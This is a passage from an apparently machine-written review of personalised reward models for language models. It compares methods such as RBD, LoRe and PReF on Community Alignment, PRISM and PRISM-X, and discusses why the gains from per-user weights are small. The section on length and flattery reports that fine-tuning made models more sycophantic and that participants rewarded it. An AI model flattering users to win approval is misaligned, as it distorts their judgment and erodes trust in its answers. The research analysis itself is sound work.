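| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss at five pairs is no larger than the spread between seeds, so it may be partly chance. But in Barreto and colleagues' simulations, five answers per user were also too few to beat a pooled model.

Signed weights also mattered much less than they had for artificial users with opposed tastes, where one criterion with signed weights replaced two with non-negative weights. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single criterion to Community Alignment, only 13 of 1,000 user fits had a negative total weight, so almost everyone's rewards pointed in the same direction.

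### Testing the method on planted tastes

If personal weights don't help, either the people hardly differ or the method can't detect how they differ. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested RBD on data in which they knew the answer.

They first created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and who judged responses to the same prompts. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs of responses. In one split of the data, a single direction for everybody predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four splits, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's direction did, whereas the difference was about zero on the real datasets.

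RBD made good predictions but often misidentified users' tastes. It matched only about half of the artificial users to their own true direction rather than to another user's, though this was 16 percentage points better than LoRe on average.

The second test used real difference vectors from PRISM, with 15 pairs per user. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding space and replaced each vector's component along it with a new one that one group of users liked and the other disliked. Accuracy was 54% without this planted preference and 83% with it, so 15 pairs per user were enough to detect a preference of this kind.

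However, the planted taste was very strong, at half the length of a typical difference vector. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of its length, so the planted component was about 32 times larger than a typical one. The only other strength tested was eight times greater, so we can't tell from these results how weak a taste can be before RBD misses it.

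Eldagla and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from the available data with one reward model's embeddings and a linear model of reward. They write that people in both datasets may have individual preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or represented differently in the embeddings.

### What the shared direction represents

The population weights produced all of RBD's gain, so it would be useful to know what they reward. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction for Community Alignment with 11 named concepts. Seven, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, aligned with it more closely than random directions would, but the largest cosine was only 0.08.

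Concept directions depend on which language model wrote the texts they are computed from, so these names do too. When Eldagla and colleagues switched to another model's texts, "diversity" no longer stood out from random directions. They recommend either reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging the concept directions over several models.

The direction is less stable than its predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but they predicted the choices in one half about equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Two developers could therefore build reward models that behave almost identically and still disagree about which concepts those models reward.

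The shared taste may also be partly specific to the dataset. The population direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, while the original reward model predicted 63.6%. The datasets differ in their people, prompts and responses, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop.

### PReF's study with volunteers

The studies above tested predictions of choices between existing responses. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether people prefer responses chosen using the weights estimated for them. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Their chart of individual results includes only 25 of the volunteers.

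Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF selected the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a revision of it. To produce the revision, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its response in many styles, such as "formal and engaging", and picked the version with the highest reward for that volunteer. They had learned the criteria from simulated users.

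Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The result shows that the whole procedure can improve on GPT-4o's plain answer, but not that the improvement came from personal weights. If nearly everybody likes engaging answers, picking the engaging revision for all 28 people would also beat GPT-4o. A reward based on average tastes could also have avoided the "rude", "unengaging" and "uncertain" styles that were available.

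To measure the value of personal weights, a study should compare the revision selected using a volunteer's own weights with one selected from the same pool using the volunteers' average weights or another volunteer's weights. Any remaining preference for the personalised revision would then be due to the difference in weights.

Some volunteers preferred the personalised version almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If Shenfeld and colleagues calculated their interval from individual win rates, its width implies that those rates had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With 15 comparisons per volunteer, chance alone would produce about 12 points. The volunteers probably differed in how much they liked the revisions, but they could have differed even if everyone had received revisions in the same style.

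### PRISM participants two years later

PRISM-X includes the baseline that PReF's study lacks. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after they had given their original ratings. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model.
- The same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' choices together.
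- The same model fine-tuned on those choices with a learned *user embedding* for each participant.
- A Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

This experiment doesn't test reward weights directly, because the user embedding is a set of ten artificial word-pieces placed before the participant's prompt and there is no separate reward model. But each embedding is similarly a weighted combination of components shared by all users, and training learns both the components and the weights.

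Participants completed four rounds. Three used the conversation types from PRISM (free choice, personal values and controversial subjects), and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, they picked the best of four opening responses, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the conversations. They also stated the most they would pay for each model per week.

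| Model | Picked after first response | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with user embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the rating gain. The user embeddings added a statistically significant 1.5 points to the ratings. Their advantage was borderline significant for first responses and prices, and not significant for which model people ranked first after the conversations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate for first responses means that someone choosing between the two fine-tuned models would pick the personalised one about 53% of the time.

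Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalise indirectly. If people who ask about certain subjects share tastes, a model can learn to infer those tastes from the prompt. Returning participants who ask about the same subjects as before would then benefit without an embedding of their own. The two-year gap is unlikely to be the main reason for the small difference, because 92% of participants agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

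### Length, flattery and consistency

Much of the advantage of fine-tuning came from length. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57, so the extra 49 characters alone would multiply them by about 1.25. Pooled fine-tuning multiplied the odds by 1.31, and fine-tuning with user embeddings by 1.46. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the model with user embeddings still did significantly better than the base model, while the advantage of pooled fine-tuning shrank more.

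Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every response from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.5 points higher on sycophancy and 0.6 higher on "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait, even at equal length. Each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.2 points higher, compared with 4.9 points for specificity. A weight vector fitted to such choices could correctly include a positive weight on flattery, and a developer would have to decide whether to use that weight.

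The participants' own answers were not fully consistent, which limits how well any model could have done. Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings of the four conversations into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave directly in the same round. The top choice matched 68.8% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs. Part of the disagreement may be because the two questions measure slightly different things.

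Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using their survey answers. When GPT-4o ranked the participant's actual conversations, it agreed with the participant on about 61% of pairs. When it held its own conversations, it agreed on 56%, and it ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time. The simulated users reproduced the broad order of the models, with fine-tuned models above the base and the base above prompting. But on the comparison that matters most for personalisation, the simulation that judged the real conversations put pooled fine-tuning ahead of user embeddings, while the real participants had put user embeddings slightly ahead.

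This makes PReF's results on PRISM weaker evidence, because GPT-4o supplied all the labels. Showing GPT-4o each pair in both orders reduces position bias but doesn't correct a wrong guess about what a person likes. Newer models and better simulation methods may guess more accurately.

### Methods that need no labelled pairs from the user

A developer may be able to personalise using text the user has already written or provided, without asking the user to compare anything. PRISM-X did this with personalised prompts. When the prompt contained only demographic facts, the average rating was 52. Adding a summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and past ratings raised it to 59, roughly level with the base model. These prompts ran on Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

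In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead train a small ranking network to pick from 64 candidate responses. Its inputs are a language model's internal representations of the question, the user's profile and each candidate. The network learns to predict which candidates overlap most in wording with what users actually wrote, and it has no parameters for individual users.

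They compared this ranker with six methods that learn from a user's labelled pairs or examples. The task was to explain why a product or place suits a particular user, and the scores measured word overlap with that user's own review-style explanation.

| Method | Labelled examples from the user? | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' ranker | No | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
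| GPO | Yes | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | Yes | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | Yes | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | Yes | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | Yes | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | Yes | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

GPO, which takes the user's labelled examples as context, did best by a small margin. The ranker matched VPL and beat PReF and LoRe without using any labelled examples from the user. Ma and colleagues then replaced each user's fitted weights or examples with another user's. This changed the score of every trained method by at most 0.0008, so the user-specific part contributed almost nothing to the scores.

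This happened because the language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so all of them were personalised to some extent. Ma and colleagues also based the labels on word overlap rather than people's choices. They marked whichever candidate shared more words with the user's text as preferred, although people don't necessarily like answers that sound like themselves. The comparison therefore shows that personal weights can be redundant when the candidates are already personalised, but it provides little evidence about how well the weights predict what people would choose.

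*Personalized RewardBench* also finds weak results for personalised reward models. For each of 2,830 questions, it pairs a response written to meet the asker's criteria with one written to avoid them. Across three subject areas, fine-tuned personalised models scored between 49% and 68%, with PAL close to chance, while the best general model scored between 72% and 76%. However, each question comes from a different user, so these methods had no earlier choices by the same user to fit weights to. The pairs also come from written criteria rather than users' choices.

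On the benchmark, adding a user's past questions directly to the reward model's input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first used those questions to predict what the user would want from the current answer, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without the history. The relevant criteria can thus depend on the question. For example, someone who asks about a film may want its historical background covered, and a fixed weight on "detail" can't represent that preference.

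### Why the gains are so small

One explanation is that people in these datasets want much the same things. This fits the null result among Community Alignment's most active annotators and the small benefit of user embeddings in PRISM-X. Annotators often disagree, but without many repeated questions we can't estimate how much of their disagreement is persistent.

A rough calculation shows how large the differences between people could be without producing a visible gain in accuracy. Suppose each reward gap is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both normally distributed, and that predictions from the shared part alone are 67% accurate, as on Community Alignment. If the personal part is typically half the size of the shared part, knowing it perfectly would raise accuracy to 69%. If the two parts are equally large, accuracy would rise to 76%.

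In practice, we have to estimate the personal part. With eight criteria and 135 training pairs, the estimation error would be about as large as a personal part half as strong as the shared part, so about half of the two-point gain would remain. If the three pairs from one choice give little more information than a single pair, only about a quarter would remain. Sampling error on the 9,010 test pairs is at least 0.3 points, so a gain this small would be hard to detect. The results on Community Alignment are therefore evidence against personal tastes as strong as the shared ones, but not against personal tastes half as strong.

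Labels are much scarcer on PRISM, where LoRe's new users had about four each. TLDR has more labels per user, and Cai and colleagues found slightly larger gains there. They also attribute the weak results on PRISM to scarce feedback. But scarcity is a less convincing explanation for the results for Community Alignment users with 250 or more pairs, unless the differences between those users are modest.

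The criteria could also be wrong, because the frozen embeddings that RBD and LoRe use may represent individual tastes poorly. The planted-taste test on PRISM can't reveal this problem, because the planted taste was a direction in the embedding space. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, personal weights over readable, subjective features improved predictions on Community Alignment, which supports this explanation. PRISM-X is some evidence against it, because Kirk and colleagues trained the language model instead of using frozen embeddings and the gain from personalization was still small, although they had the same few labels per person.

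To separate these explanations, researchers would need several hundred choices from each person, including repeated questions and pairs that others also judged. They could then test whether each person's own weights predict their choices better than another person's weights do, over both learned and named criteria. TLDR already has enough labels for part of this test. If weights fitted to 2,000 of a worker's choices still predicted that worker's remaining choices no better than another worker's weights did, scarce labels could not be the main problem for those 40 people.
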